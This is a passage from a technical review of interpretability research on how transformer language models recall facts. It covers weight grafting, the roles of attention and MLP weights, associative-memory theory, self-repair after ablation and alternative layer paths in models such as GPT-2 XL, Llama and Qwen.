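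Low scores are also less informative than high ones, because a graft can fail when its parts are incompatible, even if the finetuned weights could retrieve the fact. Hybrids sometimes assign most of their probability to common tokens such as "the" or punctuation. The researchers suspect that mixing weights produces unfamiliar combinations of features, which make the model's predictions uncertain and shift them toward frequent words.

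The examples from GPT-2 XL with finetuned weights only in the middle show a milder version of this problem. The most likely continuations were "her" and "his", followed by tokens like "the", "fellow" and common first names. These still fit a sentence about a co-star, but the hybrid gave the right name a probability of at most 0.3%. Its failure therefore looks more like a missing fact than a general breakdown.

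The experiment tested only facts that models of 1 to 3 billion parameters learned in finetuning. Facts from pretraining may work differently, since they appear in more varied texts and over a much longer period. Grafting cannot test them in the same way, because it needs an otherwise similar model that lacks the fact. Hochman and colleagues found several alternative paths to the same fact in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B without finetuning them on new facts, so multiple paths are not unique to small finetuned models. But their paths are sets of layers, which may not correspond to these two pathways.

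In Pythia and GPT-2 XL, the two pathways also leave part of the results unexplained. Finetuned weights at "starred in a movie with" recovered far more than finetuned weights at "with" alone, even with pretrained weights at the name. Nief and colleagues suggest that other tokens can also retrieve the fact, which the last token then extracts, but they did not investigate this. For example, the model could move the actor's identity from the name to "movie", retrieve the co-star there, and move the co-star's identity to "with". Finetuned weights at the tokens between the name and "with" achieved almost nothing unless "with" also had finetuned weights, so this third route may itself be a chain that needs both steps.

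## Whether attention or MLP weights carry the fact

Position grafting shows at which tokens a model can retrieve a new fact, but it swaps all the weights at a token together. To find out which weights matter, Nief and colleagues also used component grafting, which swaps only chosen parts of each layer, such as the MLP or one of the attention matrices. In Gemma and Llama, the fact came mainly from the MLPs and the attention output matrix at the last token. Results from other models are more mixed, partly because the models differ and partly because the tests measure different things.

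### Task and relation models

When grafting finetuned weights into the pretrained model succeeds, those weights may have supplied the fact itself or only a tendency to continue such sentences with an actor's name. To distinguish these possibilities, Nief and colleagues compared two finetuned models: a "task" model that learned the form of the sentence but not the fact, and a "relation" model that learned both.

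They made the first such pair by exploiting the reversal curse. A model trained on "Werner Herzog starred in a movie with Nicolas Cage" generally fails to complete "Nicolas Cage starred in a movie with". As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out, swapping the names in a sentence does not always produce a valid question, because the original fact may not imply the reverse. Co-starring is symmetric, so it avoids this problem. The task model was trained on each pair of actors in only one order, in several paraphrases, while the relation model was trained on both orders. Both models were therefore trained on the names and the sentence form, but only the relation model can answer in the second order.

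To test the parts of attention separately, the researchers also moved selected weight matrices from the relation model into the task model at the last token. Each attention layer has four such matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much a position reads from each earlier one. The value matrix extracts information from the positions being read, and the output matrix writes the result into the residual stream.

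Moving the MLPs with only the attention output matrices worked nearly as well as moving them with all the attention matrices. Most of the effect came from the last quarter of the layers (the last 4 of 16 in Llama). The query, key and value matrices made little difference, so the task model's versions already read the right information. Moving only the MLPs lowered top-5 accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama. Nief and colleagues do not specify whether these are percentage points or shares of the original accuracy, but the loss is large either way.

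The researchers also expected one half of the MLP, either the matrices that read from the residual stream or the one that writes to it, to matter more than the other. Each half recovered some performance when combined with the output matrix, but good recovery needed both. In Gemma, the output matrices and MLPs together did better than the full layers. They suspect this reflects a change in how strongly the model favours names over other kinds of word, rather than better retrieval.

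Nief and colleagues propose that the output matrix triggers a lookup in the late MLPs. If so, the two form a chain in which the MLPs depend on a signal that only the relation model's output matrix provides. But the output matrix could instead raise the co-star's logit by itself, with the MLPs raising it further. Accuracy would fall without the output matrix in either case, so the experiment shows that the matrix helps but doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

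### A hybrid of three models

The one-order model is an imperfect control because it has already learned the fact in the opposite order. For a stricter test, the researchers trained a task model on entirely different actors and facts. They then combined it with the relation model and the pretrained model in a single hybrid:

| Position | Query, key and value matrices | Output matrix | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
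| The actor's name, all layers | Task | Pretrained | Pretrained |
| Last token, second half of the layers | Task | Relation | Relation |
| Everywhere else | Pretrained | Pretrained | Pretrained |

This hybrid reached a top-5 accuracy of 63% in Gemma and 34% in Llama. Grafting the task model's attention output matrix at the name, along with its other attention matrices, raised accuracy further. Grafting the task model's MLPs there instead of its attention matrices gave about the same accuracy as grafting nothing at the name.

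The task model never saw the tested facts, so its attention matrices cannot add Streep to Reeves's vector. They can only prepare the name for later steps, for example by putting the actor's identity into a form that the last token can use. The final-token pathway is therefore a short sequence in which attention at the name prepares the actor's identity, attention at "with" collects it, and the late output matrices and MLPs turn it into the co-star.

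The first of these steps greatly helps the hybrid but is not always necessary, since Gemma reached 53% in the position-grafting experiment with finetuned weights only at "with". Nief and colleagues did not examine what the attention matrices at the name do, so calling that step preparation is an inference from what the task model could have learned.

### Why deletion and grafting can disagree

Geva and colleagues found that the answer appeared in attention outputs about twice as often as in MLP outputs. They also found that blocking attention damaged extraction more than blocking MLPs. Nief and colleagues attribute the difference to the method, because deleting a component also deletes earlier results that pass through it.

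Both findings could be true of the same model, for example if attention carries Reeves's identity to "with", a late MLP converts it into Streep, and the task and relation models differ only in the MLP.

| Component | Delete its output in the relation model | Move its weights into the task model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Recall fails, because the MLP receives no actor | No change, because the weights are the same |
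| MLP | Recall fails, because nothing supplies Streep | Recall succeeds |

Deletion identifies every component the answer depends on, including those that only pass information along. Grafting identifies the weights that distinguish a model that has learned the fact from one that has not. Attention can therefore be essential in a deletion test even if it is irrelevant in a grafting test.

The method is probably only part of the explanation. Geva and colleagues studied facts learned in pretraining. Early layers had already added these facts to the vectors at the subject, so attention could copy the answer from there. In the component-grafting experiments, the vectors at the name did not contain the new fact in usable form, so the weights applied at the last token had to supply it. Geva and colleagues also used different models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and GPT-2 XL has only a weak final-token pathway.

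Measuring a component's output also may not show where training changed the model. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) examined models finetuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices called adapters. The adapters changed only attention's query, key and value matrices. But when the researchers intervened on each layer's outputs, the MLPs accounted for 58.4% of the measured effect and attention for 41.6%, with similar shares on all four datasets. This is because the unchanged MLPs transform the changed output they receive from attention. The datasets covered Chinese and English text, code and dialogue rather than factual recall, but the same could happen with factual recall.

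### Where training can store a new fact

Adapters also allow a more direct test, because researchers can choose which weights to train. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) trained adapters on either attention or MLP weights, using CounterFact and a phone-book dataset. The MLP adapters stored the facts better in every setting tested. *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) found a similar difference for document content. Attention-only adapters scored 0.02 to 0.09 lower than MLP-only adapters on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference text that runs from 0 to 1. Adapters on both usually did worse than MLP-only adapters, despite their greater capacity.

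These comparisons depend on what the researchers hold equal. MLP matrices are usually larger than attention matrices, so an adapter of the same rank (the inner dimension of its two small matrices) has more parameters in an MLP. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) taught models synthetic facts while limiting the size of the weight changes. On the measure the researchers preferred, the totals absorbed by attention, the full MLP and the MLP's reading matrices were within 11% of one another. Attention seemed to absorb 74% more than the MLPs per constrained weight, but this was an artifact of its smaller matrices. Attention can evidently store new facts, though MLPs often do so better under ordinary finetuning.

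### Differences between model families

Grafting cannot test facts from pretraining in the same way, so researchers change internal vectors instead. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* did this for 17 models with 0.1 to 14 billion parameters from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The DeepSeek models are Qwen or Llama models trained further on output from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The researchers took 100 CounterFact prompts that the models completed correctly and ran three tests at the subject's last token:

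1. Restoration is causal tracing, applied to one attention or MLP layer at a time.
2. Severing is the test in which Meng and colleagues restored a vector but froze the attention or MLP outputs at their noised values.
3. Knockout sets five consecutive attention or MLP layers to zero and, like the attributes rate, counts top-scoring tokens related to the subject.

In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, restoring early MLPs had the largest effect. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B and the DeepSeek model based on it, restoring early attention had a larger effect, concentrated in the fourth layer. Knockout divided the models similarly, with blocked early attention sharply reducing the number of related tokens in the Qwen and DeepSeek models.

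Severing gave a different result. The table shows how much of the restored effect disappeared when the researchers severed the layers where it was most concentrated.

| Model | Attention severed | MLPs severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 1.5B | About 0% | 84% |

By this test, MLPs matter far more than attention in all four models. The researchers concluded that severing underestimates attention's role because information can take other paths around a blocked attention layer, so they relied on the knockout results instead.

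Alternatively, early attention in Qwen may deliver information that later MLPs need to look up the fact. Restoring attention's output would then improve recall by giving the MLPs a clean input, and knocking it out would impair recall by removing that input. Severing attention would have little effect if the restored vector already contained the information, while severing the MLPs would remove the lookup. All three results fit this explanation, so they do not show that Qwen's attention weights contain the facts.

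Combining the parts of a name cannot be the only reason early attention has a stronger effect in the Qwen-based models than in the GPT models. Attention may deliver the earlier part of a name to the later part, such as "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", but the difference remained when the researchers tested 100 prompts whose subjects are a single token and so have no parts to combine. No single design feature explained the difference either. Qwen and Llama use the same type of attention, in which several heads share keys and values, and the number of heads, MLP width and vocabulary size did not consistently predict which component mattered more.

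The division between families also has exceptions. Early attention contributed strongly in GPT-2 Large, and knockout experiments suggested that Llama 3.2 3B relies on it too. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 mostly behaved like the models they started from, but the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version gave inconsistent results.

Other studies confirm that early attention matters in Qwen, but they do not show that it replaces the MLPs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, traced 1,000 prompts in Qwen 2.5 7B. Attention had its largest effect in about layers 1 to 5, and the MLPs had strong effects in the middle layers. Editing both kinds of weights worked better than editing the MLPs alone. As with ROME, however, this does not show where the model normally looks up a fact. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* also found an early attention effect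 in Qwen and in Dream, a diffusion model initialized from Qwen, but described it as secondary to the early MLP site.

Restoring attention and MLP outputs together could help separate their roles. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) did this in LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model. The effect was 0.238 when restoring attention in layer 0, 0.781 when restoring the MLPs in layers 1 to 8, and 0.943 when restoring both. The researchers take this as consistent with MLPs looking up the fact using what attention wrote. But the joint effect is slightly below the sum of the separate ones, 1.019, so the effect sizes alone are not evidence that either component depends on the other. The test also cannot rule out such a dependence, because the restored MLP outputs come from the clean run and already reflect what attention delivered there.

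### Facts as associative memories

Theoretical work helps explain why the evidence is mixed, because either type of weight can store facts efficiently. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, treat weight matrices as associative memories, which store pairs of input and output vectors. Let e(Colosseum) be the vector for the Colosseum and u(Italy) the vector used to score Italy. A matrix can store facts as a sum with one term for each:

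W = u(Italy) e(Colosseum)ᵀ + u(France) e(Louvre)ᵀ + …

Multiplying this matrix by the Colosseum's vector gives

W e(Colosseum) = u(Italy) [e(Colosseum)·e(Colosseum)] + u(France) [e(Louvre)·e(Colosseum)] + …

If all vectors have length 1, the first bracket equals 1. The other brackets are small, because random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. With d dimensions, a typical dot product is about 1/√d, or 0.03 for d = 1,000. So the result is mostly u(Italy), plus some interference from the other facts.

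The interference limits how many facts fit. For a typical wrong answer, each stored fact contributes a product of two small dot products, or about 1/d. These contributions have random signs, so N of them add up to about √N/d, which remains small until N approaches d². The number of facts that a matrix with d² parameters can store is therefore roughly proportional to its parameter count, apart from logarithmic factors. With exactly perpendicular vectors, it could store only d. The single-matrix result assumes that every input has a different output, and capacity can fall to about d otherwise. An MLP that expands the vector to m neurons can store about m × d facts, which is also roughly proportional to its parameter count.

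Nichani and colleagues then consider a one-layer transformer that reads a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and has to predict the attribute. They assume that no two relations share a possible answer, so, for example, no capital is also a president. They prove the model can solve the task in two ways.

In the first, attention stores everything and the model needs no MLP. For the question about the capital of France, the value and output matrices map "France" to higher scores for every answer associated with France, such as Paris and France's president. They map "capital" to higher scores for every capital, such as Paris and Rome. If each token adds 1 to the answers it supports, Paris scores 2 and every other answer scores at most 1. This is the simplest form of the additive account, and the two tokens contribute separately, as the subject heads and relation heads do in Pythia.

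In the second, attention only copies the vectors for "France" and "capital" to the last token, and the MLP maps their sum to Paris. This is a pipeline, because the MLP can't look up the fact if attention fails to copy the vectors. The number of weights needed again grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts, and a lower bound shows that no method can do much better.

Nichani and colleagues trained small transformers on 1,024 facts built from 32 subjects and 32 relations. Models with fewer MLP parameters still reached nearly 100% accuracy if they had more attention parameters. More MLP parameters could also make up for fewer attention parameters, as long as attention was large enough to pick out the relevant tokens. Across many model shapes, the number of facts a model could learn grew linearly with its total parameters, which suggests that the trained models stored facts in both kinds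 of weight.

*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) had to restrict attention to make sure that small transformers relied on the MLP instead of memorizing facts in attention weights. The models relied on the MLP for over 99% of facts after several changes, which included fixing the value and output matrices so that they pass information on unaltered and can't act as a memory. The output matrix is also the part of attention that carried fact-specific changes in the grafting experiments.

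The theory of associative memories assumes fixed random vectors for the subjects. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model that learns these vectors can store facts in them. France's vector can contain its capital, language and currency together, and a small MLP only has to select the part that matches the relation. For N subjects and R relations, the vectors need a dimension proportional to R log N, and the MLP can be similarly narrow. Attention heads can also select the matching part without an MLP.

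To check what the MLP had learned, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a model on synthetic facts, froze its MLP, and gave the model subject vectors constructed for a new set of facts. It answered correctly. In this model, the subject vectors contained the facts, and the MLP had learned a general way to select answers from them, so an MLP could be essential to recall without storing any facts itself. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that large models may build such vectors in their intermediate layers, which would correspond to subject enrichment.

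These results show that efficiency is no reason to expect all models to store facts in the same type of weight. However, they all concern small models in which each subject is one token, and a solution can exist without large models using it.

### The order in which models learn

Nichani and colleagues also studied training in a simplified model with linear attention, perpendicular vectors and no MLP. They proved that if there are many more subjects than relations, the model first learns to use only the relation. When prompted for the capital of France, it spreads its probability over all capitals. They call this a hallucination stage because the answers are plausible but usually wrong. The model learns to use the subject only later.

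In their experiment with 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 possible answers per relation, the model began by guessing among all 32 answers, for a loss of about 3.5. The loss then stayed at about 2.1, the value for guessing among the 8 answers that fit the relation, before falling to zero. The model probably learned the relations first because each relation occurs in more training examples than each subject. A model with ordinary softmax attention and random vectors passed through a similar stage.

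*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found a comparable performance plateau in transformers trained on facts about individuals. During the plateau, the models developed attention patterns that combine the parts of a name and help extract the requested attribute. Tests with attention patterns from different points in training suggested that these patterns form before the models learn individual facts. This resembles the result from the grafted models, where attention that had learned only the task worked with weights that had learned the facts.

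In a full-sized language model, attention heads keep changing roles during training even after the model has learned to answer correctly. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) examined 40 snapshots of OLMo-7B, taken between 20 billion and 838 billion tokens of training, and the final model, trained on 2.7 trillion. They used 160 facts in 10 relations. For each predicted token, they traced contributions backwards through the network and kept only components whose contributions exceeded a threshold. They then classified these components by how widely they contributed: to most tokens, to the subject and answer, to the answers of one relation, or to the answer of one fact.

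The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Heads specific to one relation's answers increased from 8 to 78, and heads specific to one fact's answer increased from 11 to 99. The table shows how often attention heads kept their role from one snapshot to the next.

| Role of the attention head | Kept its role |
|---|---|
| General | 95% |
| Specific to one relation's answers | 72% |
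| Specific to one fact's answer | 48% |
| Subject and answer | 45% |

Heads specific to one fact often became inactive (29%) or began to contribute to a whole relation (21%). The fact-specific heads in the last of the 40 snapshots overlapped little with those in the final model (0.2, where 1 means identical sets). But the model processed almost 1.9 trillion tokens between those two points, so the low overlap does not show rapid change at the end of training.

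The 32 MLPs looked much more stable than the heads. Most were general throughout training, although many shifted towards particular relations around the time accuracy passed 80%. Hakimi and colleagues warn that their method may exaggerate this stability. They counted an MLP as having a role only if it was active in 90% of cases, compared with 10% for a head. Each MLP also contains thousands of neurons, which could change individually while the MLP's overall role stays the same. The study gives good evidence that heads are reassigned during training, but only weak evidence that MLPs are a fixed store of facts.

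### What this means for a single account of recall

Assigning lookup to early MLPs and extraction to attention may be accurate for GPT-2 XL but not for other models. Even models that recall facts in early MLPs differ in how concentrated recall is across layers. *Moir* (2026) traced MLPs in base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. Recall was most concentrated in Qwen3, earliest in Llama 3.1 8B (layers 2 to 8, with a peak at layer 4), and most spread out in OLMo 2. Removing a few neighbouring layers could therefore make recall fail completely in one model and only partly in another, even if both perform the same steps.

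Models seem to differ less in what information arrives at the last token, and when, than in which weights supply it. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) measured the layer at which information at the last token begins to control the model's output. In four architectures and eight kinds of prompt, the relation took effect in earlier layers than the subject, as Geva and colleagues had found in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Niwa and colleagues found that the balance between their two routes for the year shifted similarly from question to question in all four of their models.

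Recall could be a chain or a sum whether the fact is stored in attention or in MLPs. Attention that stores facts can add separate contributions for the subject and the relation, as in the first solution of Nichani and colleagues, or it can pass on a signal that an MLP needs. Late MLPs can use attention's output to look up the answer, or they can raise the scores of all country names regardless of the subject, as many do in Pythia.

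## Backup routes to the same fact

A model may use a component every time it recalls a fact and still give nearly the same answer after a researcher removes that component. One main explanation is self-repair, in which later components change their output after the removal and offset part of the loss. The other is that the model contains another set of layers that can produce the same fact. Self-repair doesn't require a second route, so a removal with little effect is not enough to show that one exists.

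### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied self-repair on 1,209 CounterFact prompts in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model with 32 layers. They measured the importance of each layer's attention and MLP outputs at the last token in two ways:

- The direct effect is what an output itself adds to the logit of the model's top-ranked token, with everything else held fixed.
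- The total effect is the change in that logit when the researchers replace the output with one from another prompt and let later layers respond.

For most layers and prompts, the total effect of a deletion was smaller than the direct effect. This is unexpected, because a deletion removes the direct contribution and may also remove information that later layers depend on.

The reason was that later layers changed their outputs after the deletion. For example, when McGrath and colleagues ablated attention in layer 18, attention in layer 20 added more to the top token's logit than before, while other attention outputs barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They also found that late MLPs normally lower the top token's logit, which they call erasure. After the deletion, these MLPs lowered it less.

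A toy model shows why the two responses have different implications. Suppose a component normally outputs x = u, and a later one adds f, so that the final output is

y = x + f

With complete erasure, f = −x, so y is always 0. With a perfect backup, f is 0 when x is intact and u when x is missing, so y is always u. Deleting x leaves y unchanged in both cases, even though the component normally supplies all of y in the backup case and never influences y under erasure.

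In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, deleting a layer that directly adds 2 to Italy's logit would lower the logit by only about 0.6. The compensation was roughly proportional to the ablated layer's direct effect, and for layer 23 a linear fit explained 92% of the variance.

Earlier researchers suggested that models learn backups because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. Google DeepMind trained this Chinchilla model without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

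### Mixed causes

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the test to individual attention heads and ordinary text in several model families. They defined

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes self-repair exceeded the head's contribution, so removing a helpful head raised the right token's logit.

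Layer normalization caused part of this self-repair. Removing a head's output usually shortens the final vector, so the rescaling enlarges every remaining contribution. In Pythia 1B, even heads in the last layer showed self-repair, although no later attention or MLP layer could compensate for their removal. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they treat this figure as a rough guide.

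Another part of the self-repair came from neurons that partly cancel earlier outputs. Suppose a head adds x to Italy's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, leaving a net contribution of 0.3x. Deleting the head also removes the cancellation, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect, but they differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia 160M, no neuron in the last layer was among the ten most important for self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

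The deletion test underestimates how much the head contributes directly. Neither mechanism retrieves the fact a second time, and the model has no spare copy of "Italy" in these examples.

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. They also proposed that some layers gradually refine a draft of the answer, so a later head can do a task if an earlier one has not done it. As evidence, they found that the "backup" heads in the name-choosing task also copy names in ordinary text when nothing has been deleted. But the idea does not fit every component, since heads that read the previous token do not seem to have such replacements.

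### Compensation as a standing opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation. On their account, the components that appear to compensate for a deletion were already opposing the deleted component in the intact model. An ordinary deletion cannot test this because it compares only the intact model with the damaged one. In that comparison, a component that switches on after the damage can look the same as one that always responds in proportion to its input.

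To distinguish between these possibilities, the researchers varied a signal gradually. They tested four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on pairs of statements that differed only in the attribute, asking whether each statement was true. A pair might be "The Colosseum is in the country of Italy" and the same sentence with "Spain". In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the total effect on the verdict.

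The researchers set a core neuron to different values along a scale they call the dose, λ:

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

Here m is the average of the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the current one. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. For the true statement, m = 4 and Δ = −4, which gives these doses:

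| Dose | Activation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 6 | The normal value |
| 0 | 4 | No information about which statement the model is reading |
| −1 | 2 | The value for the false statement |
| −2 | 0 | Zero ablation |

In this example, zero ablation removes the signal and also pushes the neuron past its value for the opposite answer. On the false statement, the same ablation is a dose of +2, which exaggerates the signal. A researcher who deletes the neuron therefore applies a different dose to each prompt without choosing the doses.

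At each dose, the researchers measured how much a later component contributed to the right verdict. They did this by replacing its activation with the value from the other statement and recording how far the right verdict's lead fell. Within the range of natural activations, from −1 to +1, they found that the contribution approximately follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The "own" term is the part of the component's contribution that does not depend on the core signal, and γ measures how the component responds to that signal. A component with positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on, and one with negative γ is a counterweight, which opposes it.

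For example, if own = 1 and γ = −3, the component contributes −2 in the normal run, +1 at dose 0 and +4 at dose −1. The component follows the same rule throughout, and the deletion only weakens the signal that the component opposes. Someone who compared only the normal run with a deletion might wrongly conclude that a backup had switched on.

Of 81 later directions (individual neurons or other fixed directions in the weights), 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, including 52 counterweights and 16 relays. The researchers had selected directions that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so this ratio may not hold for other components. Lines fitted at doses of −1, 0 and +1 predicted the results at −½ and +½, explaining 65 to 91% of the variance depending on the model. This is good evidence of a gradual response, although another smooth curve might fit just as well. Beyond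 −1, the response levelled off.

The weights also partly predicted which components would respond. Slopes tended to be steeper where the core neuron's write direction matched the later component's read direction, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. This supports the view that the opposition is a fixed property of the model rather than an effect of the deletion.

However, the task was to judge a statement that already contains the attribute, which may not work like recalling "Italy" from a prompt. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) found in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* that a model can depend on different components for the same fact in different question formats. They searched a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model for small sets of heads and neurons that mattered for one fact in one format. Removing such a set lowered accuracy on that fact in that format by 29 to 89%, but by at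 most 8% on the same fact in other formats or on other facts in the same format. The search rewarded this specificity, so the formats may still share some components. Even so, the result makes it risky to assume that a law found for true/false verdicts also describes open recall.

### Dormant or already active

Researchers still disagree about whether backups are inactive before a deletion. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes them as dormant. In GPT-2 small, removing the three main heads that copy the right name changed that name's lead over the other name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing those three heads together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

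To find such backups, Gong and colleagues scored each candidate by how much more its removal mattered once the main heads were gone, much as Kadu and colleagues did for a pair of heads. The score separated the known backups from other heads with an accuracy of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best score based only on the intact model reached 0.665. But comparing only two states can't show whether a head switches on abruptly or responds linearly, since its effect would grow either way. When Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the intervention on the same task, seven of the ten heads they could test responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights. At least some of these apparent backups were therefore already active.

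Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured several sources of compensation separately. They removed the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving a name in GPT-2 XL, and other parts of the model restored 0.97 logits. Heads that normally suppress the name supplied 0.32 of this by suppressing it less, other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51, and normalization accounted for the rest. This test also compared only two states, so the 0.51 could come from new activity or from further counterweights.

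Self-repair may be weaker in larger models. Gupta and colleagues tested Pythia models on copying a name from the prompt, comparing deletions that each removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The 410-million-parameter model recovered the full loss, while the 12-billion-parameter model was left with a loss of about 0.38 logits. If recall of facts stored in the weights follows the same trend, deletion tests would be more informative in larger models, but this test does not establish that it does.

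### Finding a minimal path

Hochman and colleagues looked more directly for alternative routes. They asked which layers must process the subject's tokens for the model to give the right answer, and whether a different set would also work. They tested LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each on 2,000 CounterFact prompts that the model had originally answered correctly.

The method uses two operations on the vectors at the subject's tokens:

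- **Lock** takes the vectors after one layer and copies them into all higher layers. Later tokens can still read the subject, but its vectors no longer change. If the answer survives, the subject needs no further processing.
- **Isolate** sends the subject's vectors only through a chosen list of layers. Each layer on the list receives the output of the previous one on the list. The layers in between receive vectors from a prompt about another subject, so they cannot supply the original fact.

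For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the right answer is "German". The other prompt replaces Merkel with Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English". The search proceeds as follows:

1. Lock the subject's vectors after each layer in turn. Layer 9 is the earliest one after which the model still answers "German", so the path need not go further.
2. Start from Merkel's initial token vectors and find the highest layer that can process them directly. Jumping to layer 5 makes the model answer "English", but jumping to layer 4 preserves "German". Layer 4 therefore joins the path.
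3. Take the output of layer 4 and again find the longest jump that works. This leads to layer 8.
4. Continue until the path reaches layer 9, or until locking the latest output is enough for the right answer.

This search is greedy because it takes the longest successful jump at every step. Dropping a layer from the path would require a longer jump than any that succeeded at that step, so Hochman and colleagues treat every layer on the path as necessary to it.

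To find an alternative path, they repeat the search but let it continue to the model's last layer. This allows longer jumps, which may bypass layers on the primary path.

| Result | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Mean length of primary path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Mean last layer of primary path | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Primary paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
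| Prompts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Mean length of alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Mean last layer of alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Prompts with a working hybrid path | 35.4% | 32.8% |

The lengths include the initial token vectors as one step, so the average primary path in LLaMA uses about five layers. Two thirds of LLaMA's primary paths skip no layers before they end. Skipping is much more common in Qwen, and alternative paths in both models skip many more layers at a time.

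A hybrid path joins the beginning of the primary path to the end of the alternative one. In about a third of prompts, at least one hybrid path worked. This suggests that some layers can replace others, though several layers on one path may do what a single layer does on another.

### What the paths can and cannot show

The end of a path is not always a complete summary of the subject. Hochman and colleagues tested this by changing which vectors later tokens could read. The table gives the percentage of prompts the model failed to answer correctly.

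| Change to the subject's vectors | LLaMA, primary | LLaMA, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace them with another subject's after the path ends | 99.50% | 94.95% | 99.40% | 94.35% |
| Keep only the path's final vectors, in the layers above it | 44.50% | 76.60% | 56.05% | 76.85% |
| Put the final vectors in the path's layers and all layers above it | 34.45% | 48.25% | 53.20% | 64.55% |
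| Put the final vectors in every layer | 37.00% | 61.95% | 62.65% | 78.65% |

When another subject's vectors replaced the path's output, recall almost always failed. The model therefore still uses information about the subject after the path ends, though the replacement also supplies evidence for a wrong answer. Keeping only the final vectors was enough in 55.5% of LLaMA's primary paths. In the other 44.5%, later tokens also depended on the subject's earlier vectors.

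A separate test confirmed that some layers do more than prepare input for the next layer on the path, so a path is not always a simple chain in which only the last output matters. In about half of LLaMA's primary paths and 64% of Qwen's, at least one layer also had to make correct information about the subject available to later tokens. For alternative paths, the share was over 80% in both models.

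A path fails if any of its layers is blocked, but the model can often recall the fact without that path. Blocking layer 4 would break the path in the Merkel example, but the model might still recall the fact through a path that avoids layer 4.

Some layers may still be irreplaceable, because an alternative path only has to differ from the primary one, and both may need some of the same layers. The search also scores only the model's top answer. As in other top-1 tests, a layer may look necessary because it adds the last bit of support that puts "German" ahead of "English". The layers on a path could therefore still contribute parts of a sum.

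A five-layer path also doesn't show that the model stores the fact in five places. One layer might combine "Angela" and "Merkel", another might retrieve "German", and a third might put the result into a form that attention can use. Hochman and colleagues conclude that knowledge is distributed across layers, but their method shows only which processing is needed, not what each layer stores.

They also checked whether the vectors from the other subject had distorted the search. When they instead filled skipped layers with the latest vectors from the path, average path lengths changed little, but LLaMA's alternative paths ended at layer 17.73 on average instead of 13.93, and Qwen's at 20.87 instead of 18.06. The number of layers required is therefore more reliable than the depth at which an alternative path ends.

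The main uncertainty is whether the model uses these alternatives in a normal run. The isolate operation sends early vectors directly into much later layers, which does not happen in ordinary use. Hochman and colleagues say that the deeper paths might be remnants of training that the model does not normally use. Their experiment also does not show that an alternative takes over automatically when a layer on the primary path fails. Their greedy search probably misses some paths, so the number they found is a lower bound on what the models can use under intervention.

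All these paths run through the subject's tokens, so the search did not test the final-token pathway found by weight grafting.

### Why locating a fact may not show where to edit it

Alternative routes help explain why Hase and colleagues found so little relation between causal tracing and the best layer for an edit. To make editing more like tracing, they tried not only replacing a fact but also erasing it, strengthening it, restoring the answer the model gave to a noised prompt, and forcing the right answer despite noise. Once they accounted for which layer was edited, the tracing results explained at most another 3.2% of the variance in edit success, and were of little use even for erasing a fact.

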